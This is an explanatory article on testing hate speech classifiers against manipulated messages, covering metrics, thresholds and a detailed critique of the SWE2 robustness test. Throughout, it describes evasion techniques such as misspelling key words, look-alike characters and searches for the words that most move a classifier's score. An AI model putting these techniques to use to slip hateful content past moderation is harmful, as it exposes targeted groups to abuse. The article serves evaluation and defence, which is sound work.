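# Measuring the robustness of hate speech classifiers when a share of messages is adversarially manipulated

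## Hate speech classifiers, manipulated messages and the basic measures

A hate speech classifier is a program that labels a short text, such as a post or a comment, as hateful or legitimate. Social media platforms and news sites use such programs because their users write far more than human moderators could read. Definitions of hate speech differ. In *HateDay*, a set of 240,000 hand-labelled tweets from a single day, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) count a message as hateful if it promotes violence or directly attacks, abuses or threatens a person or group because of a characteristic such as race or gender. They put swearing and insults without such a target in a separate class, "offensive".

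People who write hateful messages can change the spelling or wording to get them past a classifier. A robustness test measures how much this reduces the classifier's performance. The tester takes messages with known labels, alters a chosen fraction of them, runs the classifier on the mixture and reports a score, usually accuracy or macro F1. A *clean message* is one left as the tester collected it. A *manipulated message* is one that somebody has altered to change the classifier's decision without changing how a human reader understands it. The altered fraction, from 0 to 1, is the *manipulated share*, written r; some papers call it the attack ratio.

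### From score to label

Most classifiers calculate a score for a message before they label it. They split the message into tokens, which are words or parts of words, convert the tokens into lists of numbers, and use these to calculate the score, usually between 0 and 1. Developers tune this calculation beforehand on many messages that people have labelled. A message counts as hateful if its score is above a *threshold*, and as legitimate otherwise. Coral Project's *talk plugin toxic comments* describes a comment-system add-on that rejects any comment scoring above 0.8, unless the site's operator sets another value.

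The scores in that system come from Perspective, a free service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017. Its main score measures toxicity, which Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive someone out of a discussion. That includes much that is not hate speech. Perspective also returns an "identity attack" score, which Tonneau and colleagues used because it comes closest to their definition of hate.

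In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, a review of 241 papers that use or study the service, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) warn against reading a score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the message is hateful. Jigsaw scaled the scores on data in which half the comments were toxic, a mixture unlike any real comment section. Researchers have mostly picked their thresholds study by study, often without reporting them. In *HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs*, Becker, Jongen and colleagues (2026) set the threshold for their attack tests at 0.356 for Perspective, 0.37 for OpenAI's moderation service and 0.5 for TweetHate, an open-source model. A comment with a Perspective score of 0.6 would count as hate in their tests, but a site that kept the add-on's default threshold of 0.8 would publish it immediately.

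In a robustness test, accuracy and macro F1 change only when a manipulation moves a message's score across the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8, a misspelling that lowers a hateful message's score from 0.95 to 0.82 leaves the label unchanged, but one that lowers it from 0.81 to 0.79 turns a detection into a miss.

### From the 2017 misspelling tests to the detectors of 2026

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine sample phrases from Perspective's demonstration page and altered the abusive words by hand. They did this on 24 February 2017, soon after the page opened. They doubled or swapped letters, or put dots or spaces between them. The original phrases had scored between 79% and 91%, and the altered ones scored between 2% and 20%. Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one phrase's score from 84% to 20%.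 The experimenters could see only the model's scores. They also found errors in the other direction, since the same phrase with "you're not an idiot" still scored 73%.

Nine hand-picked phrases can show that a classifier fails, but not how often. The attack studies of 2018 automated the alterations. In one of them, described in *Not-in-Perspective* (Alexiou and Mertoguno, 2026), Jain and colleagues collected Perspective's scores for many texts, trained a second model on those scores and used that model to calculate their alterations. *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018) tested automatic alterations on seven research classifiers, and also noted that most of the 2017 edits had become much less effective against Perspective.

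Jigsaw later updated the model. In a 2022 rescoring published in *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2023), the phrase with "idiiot" scored 0.88, higher than the correctly spelled version had scored in 2017. But Alexiou and Mertoguno report that inserting "not" still distorts the service's scores. As Hartmann and colleagues point out, Jigsaw retrained the model without version numbers or a public log of changes, so any robustness figure for Perspective applies only to the day of the test. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service closes after 31 December 2026, and nobody will be able to repeat the measurements after that.

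Tests in 2025 and 2026 mostly cover fine-tuned encoders, hosted moderation services and, increasingly, general language models used as filters. An encoder, such as BERT or RoBERTa, is a neural network that learns to represent text by training on a large general collection; fine-tuning trains it further on labelled examples of hate. Becker and colleagues tested six open-source detectors, including TweetHate, alongside Perspective and two versions of OpenAI's moderation service. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) audits AutoMod, the filter that the streaming site Twitch offers for live chat, and includes altered spellings of 50 sensitive fragments.

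A language model needs no special training to detect hate speech, only an instruction to label the message. Becker and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to label their data, and on messages that people had already labelled it reached an F1 score (a measure combining missed hate and false alarms) of 0.865 for the hateful class. The best specialised detector they ran, TweetHate, reached 0.844. Tonneau and colleagues found in 2024 that prompted models performed worse than specialised ones, but they tested small models of about eight billion parameters, so that ranking does not necessarily apply to the models of 2026.

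### Why people alter messages, and how

The obvious motive for manipulating a message is to get it past a classifier that would block it. In *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025) describe a user who rewords a flagged post, keeping its meaning, until it passes the detector. A writer whose hateful post already passes has no reason to change it. Ye and colleagues add that altered spellings also defeat the muting lists readers use to hide unwanted words.

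People also alter spellings for reasons other than avoiding detection. *CRYPTEXT* (2023), a database of altered spellings from real posts, includes forms such as "democRATs", where the capitals add an insult. Sperduti and Moreo (2025), in *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing*, note that people also use nonstandard spellings to show emphasis, as in "goooood", or to signal dialect or group membership.

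Chai and colleagues sort alterations by the level of text they affect. At the character level, the writer inserts, deletes, swaps or replaces characters, as when "stupid" becomes "stupd". This works because a program with a fixed list of whole words has no entry for "stupd", and a program that uses parts of words breaks it into tokens whose numerical forms may have little to do with the original word. Sperduti and Moreo recount an experiment on two French versions of BERT, with 100 misspelled words from each of three collections. The average similarity between the numerical forms of the misspelled and the correct word was 39% in medical texts, 27% in emails and 19% in legal texts.

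Word-level changes add, remove or replace whole words. For example, "they are idiots" becomes "they are knuckleheads". Every word is spelled correctly, so a spell-checker has nothing to fix. Sentence-level changes rewrite the whole message, so "nobody wants you here" might become "this place was nicer before you came". Attackers can combine the levels, but the more text they replace, the less certain it is that readers will still understand the message the same way.

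### Manipulation, typos and random noise

Experimenters use random noise to imitate ordinary typos, which are accidental and can land on any word. For example, *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* (2026) reports a test on 3,000 tweets with random deletions, substitutions and insertions at rates of 5%, 10% and 15%. At 15% insertion, the new model had an F1 score of 85.82%, against 81.20% for the model it was meant to improve on. This is useful evidence about messy typing but weak evidence about an adversary, because the errors fall at random.

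Sperduti and Moreo cite an experiment by Agarwal and colleagues (2007), who added spelling noise to up to 40% of the words in texts that a program had to sort by topic. Accuracy fell less than they expected, which they explained by noting that many of the damaged words carried little information. Someone who manipulates a message on purpose targets the one or two words that decide the score, so changing a single letter can do more harm than random noise across the whole message. Hosseini and colleagues found that Perspective was fairly robust to random errors in toxic words but failed when they chose the errors after watching its score.

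Some papers test both kinds of change, and the results for each need to be read separately. *Calling the Bluff* (2026) uses a sample of 500 messages to test a harmful-chat detector that works through a chain of reasoning. The tests include random deletion of 30% of characters and TextFooler, a program that searches for word substitutions that flip the detector's decision. Replacing characters with similar-sounding or similar-looking ones raised F1 by 0.011, which the paper sensibly does not treat as a benefit. Without uncertainty estimates, a difference this small may be only sampling error.

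Automatic attacks only approximate what people do. *Perturbations in the Wild* (2022) examined TextBugger, a program known for imitating human typos, and found that 51.6% of the altered offensive words it produced appeared in real Reddit comments, but only 7.1% in comments on online news. A classifier may fail on spellings that hardly anyone uses, and it may pass a scripted test yet remain vulnerable to a person who looks for its weak spot. *Baszta* (2026), on a Polish safety classifier, acknowledges the second problem. Its clean-up step, which restores look-alike letters and broken-up words before classification, raised macro F1 under look-alike letters from 0.477 to 0.496, the score on unaltered messages. The paper says this shows protection against alterations its developers could generate, but not against an attacker who adapts to the defence.

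### Counting the errors

All the usual measures come from the *confusion matrix*, a table that compares the classifier's decisions with the correct labels. In an invented test set of 1,000 clean messages, 100 are hateful and 900 are legitimate, so the *prevalence* π, the share of hateful messages, is 0.1.

| | Flagged as hateful | Passed as legitimate | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Hateful messages | 80 | 20 | 100 |
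| Legitimate messages | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 125 | 875 | 1,000 |

Accuracy is the fraction of all messages that the classifier labels correctly. Precision is the fraction of flagged messages that are hateful. *Hate recall* is the fraction of hateful messages that the classifier flags, and the *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of legitimate messages that it flags.

F1 is the harmonic mean of the precision P and recall R of one class, 2PR / (P + R), and is low if either is low. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics and a Critical Reflection*, gives an equivalent form that is easier to compute: twice the number of messages correctly assigned to the class, divided by the number assigned to it plus the number that belong to it. *Macro F1* is the average of the two classes' F1 scores, weighted equally regardless of class size.

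The last column below belongs to a program that does no work at all and labels every message legitimate.

| Measure | Calculation | Invented classifier | Everything legitimate |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Accuracy | (80 + 855) / 1,000 | 0.935 | 0.900 |
| Precision | 80 / 125 | 0.640 | undefined |
| Hate recall | 80 / 100 | 0.800 | 0 |
| False-alarm rate | 45 / 900 | 0.050 | 0 |
| F1, hateful | 2 × 80 / (125 + 100) | 0.711 | 0 |
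| F1, legitimate | 2 × 855 / (875 + 900) | 0.963 | 0.947 |
| Macro F1 | (0.711 + 0.963) / 2 | 0.837 | 0.474 |

The do-nothing program misses all 100 hateful messages and still comes within 3.5 percentage points of the real classifier on accuracy. Macro F1 separates the two clearly. The rarer hate is, the worse the problem gets. Tonneau and colleagues found that hateful messages made up 0.7% of tweets on average across their languages and countries. At that prevalence, labelling everything legitimate would be 99.3% accurate, while the invented classifier, if it kept its recall and false-alarm rate, would manage only 94.9%. (Both percentages are calculations from the published average; *HateDay* does not report them.)

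*Hate Speech Detection* (2018) observes that existing studies had mainly reported micro-averages, which pool the decisions of all classes, and that very few gave results for each class. Opitz shows that micro-averaged F1 equals accuracy in this kind of evaluation. Papers also define macro F1 differently, and some use the term for the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall. On the invented test set, that definition gives 0.840 instead of 0.837, which is a harmless difference, but Opitz cites a proof that the two definitions can differ by as much as 0.5.

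All of these numbers depend on the threshold as well as the classifier. Suppose that a lower threshold lets the invented classifier catch 90 of the 100 hateful messages but produces 135 false alarms. Hate recall rises to 0.90, but accuracy falls to 0.855, below that of the do-nothing program, and macro F1 falls to 0.734, even though the messages and the model are the same as before. A tester who wants to know how manipulation affects a classifier therefore has to set the threshold on clean messages and keep it fixed. Otherwise, the reported drop will mix the effect of the attack with the effect of changing the threshold.

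## How a test manipulates a chosen share of messages

Mou, Ye and Lee (2020), in *SWE2*, tested hate speech classifiers by misspelling one word per message in a growing share of the test messages, from none to all. The classifiers are now old, but the procedure is still worth following step by step because Mou and colleagues describe nearly all of it and published enough numbers for a reader to check the results against each other.

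SWE2 is also the name of their own classifier. It picks out one "target" word that seems to matter most in a message and represents it by its letters and probable pronunciation. Two more networks process the words before and after the target. A misspelled word usually still looks and sounds much like the original, so this design should handle misspellings better than one that uses only whole words. Mou and colleagues compared SWE2 with seven other classifiers, but they report results on manipulated messages for only one of the seven. That one is Zhang'18, a word-based network published by Zhang and colleagues in 2018, which performed best of the seven on clean messages.

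### The steps of the SWE2 test

The messages are tweets from four sources. Two are older research collections, one by Waseem and Hovy and one by Davidson and colleagues, from which Mou and colleagues dropped all tweets labelled merely offensive. ElSherief, Kulkarni and colleagues built the third for *Hate Lingo* (2018) by searching Twitter for hate words. The fourth is a set of random tweets that Mou and colleagues gathered to serve as legitimate messages.

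| Source | Hateful | Legitimate |
|---|---:|---:|
| Waseem and Hovy | 2,778 | 7,133 |
| Davidson and colleagues | 1,294 | 3,925 |
| Tweets found by hate words | 12,631 | 0 |
| Newly gathered random tweets | 0 | 72,457 |
| Total | 16,703 | 83,515 |

One tweet in six is hateful. Mou and colleagues split the tweets at random, using 80% to train the classifiers, 10% to tune their settings and 10% to test them. If the split kept the same proportion of hateful tweets, the test set has about 10,020 tweets, of which about 1,670 are hateful. They manipulate only test tweets, so the classifiers can't learn the misspellings before the test.

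To manipulate a tweet, a program picks a word in it that appears in a dictionary of hate words, or any word at random if there are none. It then considers three ways of misspelling that word: swapping two neighbouring letters, deleting a character, or substituting a similar character, as when "trash" becomes "tr@sh". The Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network that turns a sentence into a list of numbers, is applied to the original and to each misspelled version. The program keeps the version whose numbers are farthest from those for the original.

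The misspellings come from *TextBugger* (2018), an attack program with five kinds of edit. Mou and colleagues left out two of them. Replacing a hate word with one of similar meaning can make the message no longer hateful, and splitting a word with a space may make the message hard to read.

The SWE2 attack omits the step that makes TextBugger dangerous, which is finding the words that most affect the classifier. TextBugger removes each word in turn, measures how the classifier's score changes, and then edits the words that matter most. In its tests on movie reviews, altering 10% of the words at random changed the classifier's decision on 0.8% to 2.7% of the reviews, while altering a similar or smaller number of well-chosen words changed it on 80% to 95%. The SWE2 attack never queries the classifier (such limits on an attacker are part of the attack budget). It assumes that a listed hate word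 matters, and if a tweet has no listed word, it makes no assumption about which words matter. One advantage is that every classifier can be tested on exactly the same altered tweets.

Mou and colleagues raise the manipulated share, r, from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, and they alter the same share of both classes. At r = 0.1, the program misspells a word in 10% of the hateful tweets and 10% of the legitimate ones. Mou and colleagues give two reasons for altering legitimate tweets, even though the people who post them have no filter to evade. First, if only the hateful tweets contained misspellings, a classifier could do well by treating unknown words as a sign of hate, regardless of the tweet's meaning. Second, legitimate users also make typos.

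Classifiers can learn to associate unknown words with one class. Gröndahl and colleagues trained the Zhang network on a small collection of tweets and found that it correctly passed 89% of tweets that were offensive but not hateful, far more than the other classifiers did. This was because its vocabulary was small. On average, over 40% of the words in these tweets were missing from it, and the network had learned to associate unknown words with harmless text. A classifier that instead associated them with hate would flag every misspelled tweet. It would look perfectly robust in a test that altered only hateful messages, but altering legitimate ones as well would reveal its false alarms.

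### Results at 0%, 50% and 100%

| Manipulated share | SWE2, accuracy | SWE2, macro F1 | Zhang'18, accuracy | Zhang'18, macro F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 0.975 | 0.953 | 0.957 | 0.927 |
| 50% | 0.967 | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.887 |
| 100% | 0.951 | 0.902 | 0.841 | 0.783 |

SWE2's accuracy is 2.4 percentage points lower on the fully manipulated test set than on the clean one, and Zhang'18's is 11.6 points lower. Labelling every tweet legitimate would give an accuracy of 0.833 here, barely less than Zhang'18's under full manipulation. Accuracy alone does not show whether the new errors are missed hate speech or false alarms, but a reader can estimate this from accuracy, macro F1 and the class sizes together.

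SWE2's loss is small, about the same size as the effect of changing the class balance. When Mou and colleagues removed legitimate tweets until the two classes were equal in size, SWE2's accuracy on clean messages fell from 0.975 to 0.953, while its macro F1 stayed at 0.953.

SWE2 also has an advantage over the baseline. It normally takes the word with the strongest sentiment as its target. If no word stands out, it looks for one that differs by at most two characters from an entry in a dictionary of hate words, the same dictionary that the attack uses. Swapping two letters or deleting one usually keeps a word within that distance. The defence is therefore well matched to this attack, and the test doesn't show how SWE2 would perform against an attack with a different word list or heavier misspelling.

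To help the baseline, Mou and colleagues first ran a spelling corrector on the tweets. This generally reduced the damage, but not reliably. In one tweet, the corrector changed a misspelling of "bring" to "brain". SWE2 outperformed the baseline with or without the corrector.

Zhang'18 may not have been the right baseline for comparison. Mou and colleagues chose it because it did best on clean tweets, but *An Effective, Robust and Fairness-aware Hate Speech Detection Framework* (Mou and Lee, 2024) later found that clean performance was a poor guide to robustness. Two of its best baselines on clean messages were the most vulnerable under attack. The most robust baseline, a simple statistical model by Waseem and Hovy that counts short character or word sequences, had the second-lowest accuracy on clean messages. The same model was included in the 2020 comparison, where it reached 0.950 on clean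 tweets, only 0.7 points behind Zhang'18. It might have done better than Zhang'18 on the misspelled tweets.

### Why accuracy should fall along a straight line

The intermediate steps from 10% to 90% look like nine additional measurements. For accuracy, they add nothing to the two ends.

Suppose that the tester prepares a manipulated version of every test message. For each message, let c be 1 if the classifier labels the clean version correctly and 0 if it does not, and let m be the same for the manipulated version. The average of c over all messages is the clean accuracy, A(0). The average of m is the accuracy when every message is manipulated, A(1). Now the tester picks a share r of the messages at random and swaps in their manipulated versions. Each message counts with its m with probability r, and with its c with probability 1 − r. The expected accuracy is therefore

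A(r) = (1 − r) × A(0) + r × A(1)

This is a straight line from A(0) to A(1) only if the classifier, its threshold and the attack are fixed, and the choice of messages does not depend on how hard they are. Drawing the same share separately from each class, as in the SWE2 test, does not change the result.

*Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2017; first appeared in 2014) sets out the underlying model for security tests in general. It describes test data under attack as a mixture of manipulated and untouched samples, and the tester sets the manipulated share separately for each class. Accuracy measured on such a mixture therefore changes linearly with the manipulated share.

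Rearranging the formula shows that the loss of accuracy at a share r is r × (A(0) − A(1)). At r = 0.5, the loss is half of what it would be if every message were manipulated, and at r = 0.1 it is a tenth. The manipulated share is a weight in an average, so raising it does not make the attack on any single message stronger. The abstract of the SWE2 paper calls the manipulation of 50% of messages an "extreme adversarial attack" and reports an accuracy of 0.967, but accuracy falls to 0.951 when every message is manipulated, still with one misspelling each.

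Hate recall and the false-alarm rate also change linearly with r, since each is an average over the messages of one class. Macro F1 generally does not, because the denominator of F1 includes the number of flagged messages, which changes with r. But anyone with the confusion matrices for the clean and fully manipulated test sets can weight them by the share of each kind of message and calculate the expected macro F1 for any r in between.

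### The published figures do not quite fit

The formula makes a prediction for the 50% results, which is simply the midpoint between the two ends. For SWE2 this is (0.975 + 0.951) / 2 = 0.963, and for Zhang'18 it is (0.957 + 0.841) / 2 = 0.899. (These predictions and the checks below are calculations from the published figures, on the assumption that the test set has 10,022 tweets and that one in six is hateful.)

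| At 50% manipulated | Predicted accuracy | Published accuracy | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SWE2 | 0.963 | 0.967 | +0.4 points |
| Zhang'18 | 0.899 | 0.919 | +2.0 points |

Some difference is normal, because one random half of the tweets may be slightly easier than the other. Its size depends on how many of the classifier's decisions the manipulation changes. To lose 11.6 points, Zhang'18 must mislabel at least 1,160 tweets that it labelled correctly when they were clean. It may also label some tweets correctly that it had mislabelled before, so the total number of changed decisions is between about 1,160 and 2,030. When a tester draws half the messages at random, the number of correct labels typically varies by about 17 to 23 around its expected value. This is about 0.2 points of accuracy, so chance does not explain a gap of 2 points.

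SWE2's gap of 0.4 points is also larger than random choice would normally produce, but it is small enough that a slightly different run of the experiment might account for it. The paper reports 0.967 in one place and 0.966 in another for what appears to be the same test.

The baseline's larger gap has several possible causes. Mou and colleagues may not have chosen the messages at random. If they took them in file order, for example, the first half could have contained more tweets that are easy to classify even when misspelled. They may also have retrained the network between one share and the next, and two training runs of the same network rarely give identical classifiers. The attack may have produced new misspellings at each step, although such differences should mostly cancel out over thousands of tweets.

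A reporting error is also possible, because the two 50% figures for Zhang'18 are inconsistent. An accuracy of 0.919 means about 812 errors. Macro F1 is highest if all of them are false alarms, since a missed hateful tweet lowers the hateful class's F1 more than a false alarm does. The classifier would then correctly flag all 1,670 hateful tweets, with an F1 of 0.804 for the hateful class and 0.949 for the legitimate class, giving a macro F1 of 0.877. The published 0.887 is impossible with this many errors and this class mixture. If the macro F1 is right, the accuracy must have been at least about 0.927, which would make the gap from the straight line even larger.

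The paper does not explain how the authors chose the messages or whether they retrained the classifiers, so it does not settle the matter. The choice of messages cannot affect the results at 0% and 100%, where none or all of them are manipulated, so those are the figures to use when comparing the two classifiers.

### How the tweets were collected

The accuracy figures also depend on which tweets the classifiers had to tell apart. About three quarters of the hateful tweets come from ElSherief and colleagues, who searched a sample of Twitter's public stream for expressions from Hatebase, an online dictionary of hate terms. They then ran the results through Perspective, another classifier, and kept tweets that scored at least 0.8 for toxicity and at least 0.5 for attacking another commenter. Human annotators agreed that 97.8% of a sample of the resulting tweets against individuals were hateful,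 so the labels are good. But this selection kept only tweets that contained a known hate term and that Perspective had already scored as abusive.

The legitimate tweets went through the opposite filter. Mou and colleagues started with 800,000 random English tweets and removed those that contained the listed hate words or had a negative sentiment score. The 72,457 tweets they used make up 87% of the legitimate class. They read 2,000 of these and found no hate speech. By design, they also removed nearly everything a classifier could easily confuse with hate speech, such as angry posts, complaints, and posts that quote a hate word to criticise it.

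A crude program that flags every tweet containing a listed word, and no others, would do well on this data. By the paper's word counts, 12,278 of the 16,703 hateful tweets contain at least one listed word. (The paper gives this total as 12,378, but its other counts add up only with the lower number.) The program would miss the other 4,425 hateful tweets, and it could wrongly flag tweets only among the 11,058 legitimate ones from the two older collections. Its accuracy would therefore be between 0.846 and 0.956, depending on how many of those legitimate tweets contain a listed word. The upper end is almost exactly the accuracy of Zhang'18 on clean tweets.

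Mou and colleagues report that SWE2 detected 99.1% of the hateful tweets with one listed word and all of those with several, but only 69.0% of those with none. They do not say whether these percentages cover the test tweets alone or the whole collection. If the percentages cover the whole collection, about 93% of the hateful tweets that SWE2 missed were among the quarter with no listed word. Hate without well-known slurs is common on real platforms, and SWE2 missed nearly one in three messages of that kind even without manipulation.

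Manipulating the same percentage of both classes does not treat them equally, because the program misspells a word from its list where it finds one and a random word otherwise. Most hateful tweets therefore have their most telling word misspelled. Most legitimate tweets, including the 72,457 added ones, contain no listed word, so the typo falls on a word that may not matter. Even when every tweet is manipulated, only 12% to 23% of all tweets have a listed word misspelled. The rest get a random typo, which according to *TextBugger* rarely changes a decision, at least on movie reviews.

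Mou and colleagues also ran an ablation study, which means that they removed parts of SWE2 to see what each part contributed.

| Version of SWE2 | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, 50% | Macro F1, clean | Macro F1, 50% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Complete | 0.975 | 0.966 | 0.953 | 0.934 |
| Without the target's letters | 0.959 | 0.956 | 0.928 | 0.923 |
| Without the target's pronunciation | 0.960 | 0.958 | 0.931 | 0.926 |
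| Without either | 0.957 | 0.956 | 0.923 | 0.923 |
| Without the surrounding words | 0.940 | 0.915 | 0.863 | 0.821 |

They conclude that every part helps, both on clean messages and under attack, and the results at these two shares support this. The version without letters or pronunciation uses only the words around the target word, yet on clean tweets it is as accurate as Zhang'18. When the attack manipulates half of the tweets, its accuracy falls by only 0.1 points, presumably because it already made little use of the altered words.

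The parts that process the target word add 1.8 points of accuracy on clean tweets and 1.0 points when 50% are manipulated. If the accuracy of the version without them changed linearly with the manipulated share, it would be about 0.955 at 100%, slightly above the 0.951 that Mou and colleagues report for the complete SWE2. These two numbers are too close to rank the versions, particularly since the published figures deviate from a straight line elsewhere. But they provide no evidence that processing the target word's letters and sounds still helps when every message is misspelled, the situation SWE2 was designed for.

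The classifier may recognise hate speech so well without the most important word partly because of another filter used to collect the tweets. For their main collection, ElSherief and colleagues wanted attacks on specific people, so they kept only tweets that mention another account and also contain a word such as "you" or "your". Mou and colleagues replaced each account name with the word "USER". Most hateful tweets in the test therefore contain both "USER" and a form of "you", which many random tweets do not, and the legitimate tweets contain few negative words. A single misspelling leaves these clues intact, so they may explain some of SWE2's robustness. The published experiments cannot separate their effect from a real ability to read misspelled words.

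### Other ways of choosing the messages

Many tests alter only hateful messages, because only the people who write them have a reason to avoid detection. Mou and colleagues also tried this and reported a "similar pattern", but gave no figures. Gröndahl and colleagues altered every hateful message in their test sets and no others. In one attack, they swapped two inner letters in words of four or more letters. This lowered the Zhang network's F1 score for the hateful class from 0.76 to 0.27 on Waseem and Hovy's tweet dataset. Running a spell-checker before classification raised the score back to 0.68.

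This looks far worse than the fall from 0.957 to 0.841 in the SWE2 test, although both tests used the same type of network. But Gröndahl and colleagues could misspell several words in each message, and they report only the F1 score of the hateful class. In the SWE2 test, legitimate tweets account for five sixths of the accuracy figure. A test that alters only hateful messages cannot reduce accuracy by more than the share of messages that are hateful.

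In their 2024 paper, Mou and Lee also manipulated only hateful messages, 1,000 for each of six attack methods. For Zhang'18 under character-level misspelling, they report a hate speech detection precision of 0.828. But on a set that contains only hateful messages, precision is 1 for any classifier that flags at least one, so either the figure is actually recall, or Mou and Lee added legitimate messages that they do not describe. The figure is close to the 0.841 from 2020, but the two measure different things on different collections. On clean messages from the new collection, which has nearly as many legitimate messages as hateful ones, Zhang'18 had an accuracy of only 0.860.

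*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* also alters only hateful messages, and measures the fraction of altered messages that the detector then labels as non-hate. It repeats the attacks on a new random sample of hateful messages, which is a useful check on how much the results depend on which messages were picked.

Other tests manipulate only messages that the classifier initially gets right. *SemRoDe* (2024), a paper on defending text classifiers against word replacement, uses an evaluation framework whose attack program skips messages that are already misclassified. These still count as errors in accuracy under attack, which is the number of failed attacks divided by the number of all messages. An attacker would also leave alone hateful messages that the classifier already misses, but skipping errors means that accuracy can only go down. In the SWE2 procedure, a misspelling can accidentally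 correct an earlier mistake, and the accuracy figure includes these corrections.

The invented classifier from the previous section shows how much the choice matters. It detects 80 of 100 hateful messages and passes 855 of 900 legitimate ones. Suppose the attack would turn 44 of the 80 detections into misses and, by accident, 4 of the 20 misses into detections. Among the legitimate messages, it would turn 27 correct decisions into false alarms and 9 false alarms into correct decisions.

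| Messages that the tester alters | Accuracy | Hate recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0.935 | 0.80 | 0.050 |
| A random half of each class | 0.906 | 0.60 | 0.060 |
| All | 0.877 | 0.40 | 0.070 |
| All hateful ones | 0.895 | 0.40 | 0.050 |
| All that the classifier labelled correctly | 0.864 | 0.36 | 0.080 |

Accuracy under attack ranges from 0.864 to 0.906, even though the classifier and the attack are the same in every row. Without reporting a false number, a tester could make the classifier look robust by altering a random half of the messages, or make the attack look powerful by skipping messages the classifier already gets wrong.

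The percentage in a robustness test sometimes refers to how much of each message is altered, rather than to the share of messages manipulated. Yu, Choi and Kim (2024), in *Don't be a Fool*, tested detectors of offensive Korean comments at "attack rates" of 30%, 60% and 90%, meaning the share of words altered within a sentence. The 15% in *Multiclass Hate Speech Detection with RoBERTa-OTA* likewise describes how heavily the tester damages each text. Deleting characters at that rate lowered the new model's F1 score by 18.9 points and the older model's by 21.3.

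Such tests make the attack on each message stronger as the percentage rises, so the scores need not fall in a straight line. For a Korean BERT model trained on clean text, Yu and colleagues report a macro F1 of 78.6 on the original comments, then 75.2, 68.0 and 62.4 at the three rates. The score fell about twice as much in the second step as in the first, although both steps raised the rate by the same amount. The measurement at 30% shows that the model tolerates a few altered words fairly well, which could not be inferred from the scores on the original comments and at the highest rate alone.

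In their spam filter example, Biggio and colleagues manipulated all of the spam and none of the legitimate mail, and varied the number of words the spammer could insert or disguise in each message. They compared eight versions of the filter by how much spam each caught while blocking at most 10% of legitimate mail. The eight performed about equally well with no words changed, but every version's score fell to zero at somewhere between 30 and 50 changed words.

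## What accuracy and macro F1 hide about each class

Mou and colleagues report SWE2's accuracy and macro F1 on manipulated tweets, but not how many hateful tweets it missed or how many legitimate ones it flagged. Its accuracy was 2.4 points lower on the fully manipulated test set than on the clean one. That drop could come from flagging a slightly larger share of the roughly 8,350 legitimate tweets, or from missing a much larger share of the 1,670 hateful ones. The two published scores and the class sizes are enough to reconstruct both error counts.

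### Recovering the errors from the totals

A two-class confusion matrix has four counts, but only two of them can vary freely once the size of each class is known, as Fazekas and Kovács (2023) explain in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*. The number of misses is the number of hateful messages minus those the classifier flags, and the number of false alarms is the number of legitimate messages minus those it passes. Two different scores, such as accuracy and macro F1, therefore normally determine the whole matrix, apart from rounding.

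Let π be the share of hateful messages, E the error rate (1 minus accuracy) and h the hate recall. The four cells, as shares of all test messages, are then:

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | πh | π(1 − h) |
| Legitimate | E − π(1 − h) | 1 − E − πh |

The F1 score of a class is twice its correct decisions, divided by that same number plus all errors that involve the class. With only two classes, every error involves both. A missed hateful message, for example, is also a message wrongly assigned to the legitimate class. The same E therefore appears in both formulas:

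F1 (hateful) = 2πh / (2πh + E)

F1 (legitimate) = 2(1 − E − πh) / (2(1 − E − πh) + E)

Macro F1 is the average of the two, so h is the only unknown left. A reader can find it by trial and error, or solve for it directly. With A for accuracy and M for macro F1:

q = E × (M(1 + A) − A) / (4(1 − M))

πh = (A − √(A² − 4q)) / 2

For SWE2 under full manipulation, accuracy (A) is 0.951 and macro F1 (M) is 0.902. This gives q = 0.1011 and πh = 0.1219, so the hateful tweets SWE2 correctly flagged make up 12.2% of the test set. All hateful tweets together make up 16.7%, so hate recall is 0.1219 / 0.1667, or 0.73.

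The clean results make h easier to calculate because Mou and colleagues report each class's F1 score. The hateful class has an F1 of 0.921 for SWE2 and 0.879 for Zhang'18, and the first formula gives h from these scores without using macro F1.

| | SWE2, clean | SWE2, 100% | Zhang'18, clean | Zhang'18, 100% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Accuracy, published | 0.975 | 0.951 | 0.957 | 0.841 |
| Macro F1, published | 0.953 | 0.902 | 0.927 | 0.783 |
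| Hate recall | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.039 | 0.185 |
| Hateful tweets missed | 210 | 448 | 105 | 47 |
| Legitimate tweets flagged | 41 | 43 | 326 | 1,547 |

(The last four rows are calculations from the published figures. They assume 10,022 test tweets, of which one in six is hateful, and macro F1 as the average of the two class F1 scores.)

When every tweet contained a misspelling, SWE2 missed about twice as many hateful tweets, while its false alarms hardly changed. Nearly all of the 2.4-point drop in accuracy came from hateful tweets it no longer caught. It still classified 95% of all tweets correctly, but it missed 27% of the hateful ones.

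Because the published scores have only three decimals, SWE2's hate recall could lie anywhere from 0.85 to 0.90 on clean tweets and from 0.72 to 0.75 under full manipulation, so missed hate grew by a factor of between 1.7 and 2.8. The random split may also have put slightly more or fewer hateful tweets into the test set than one in six, which would typically move the recall figures by about two points, all in the same direction. More decimals would have narrowed the ranges a great deal. For a test set of 1,000 cases with three reported scores, *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) finds nine confusion matrices that fit the scores at two decimals, but only one at four.

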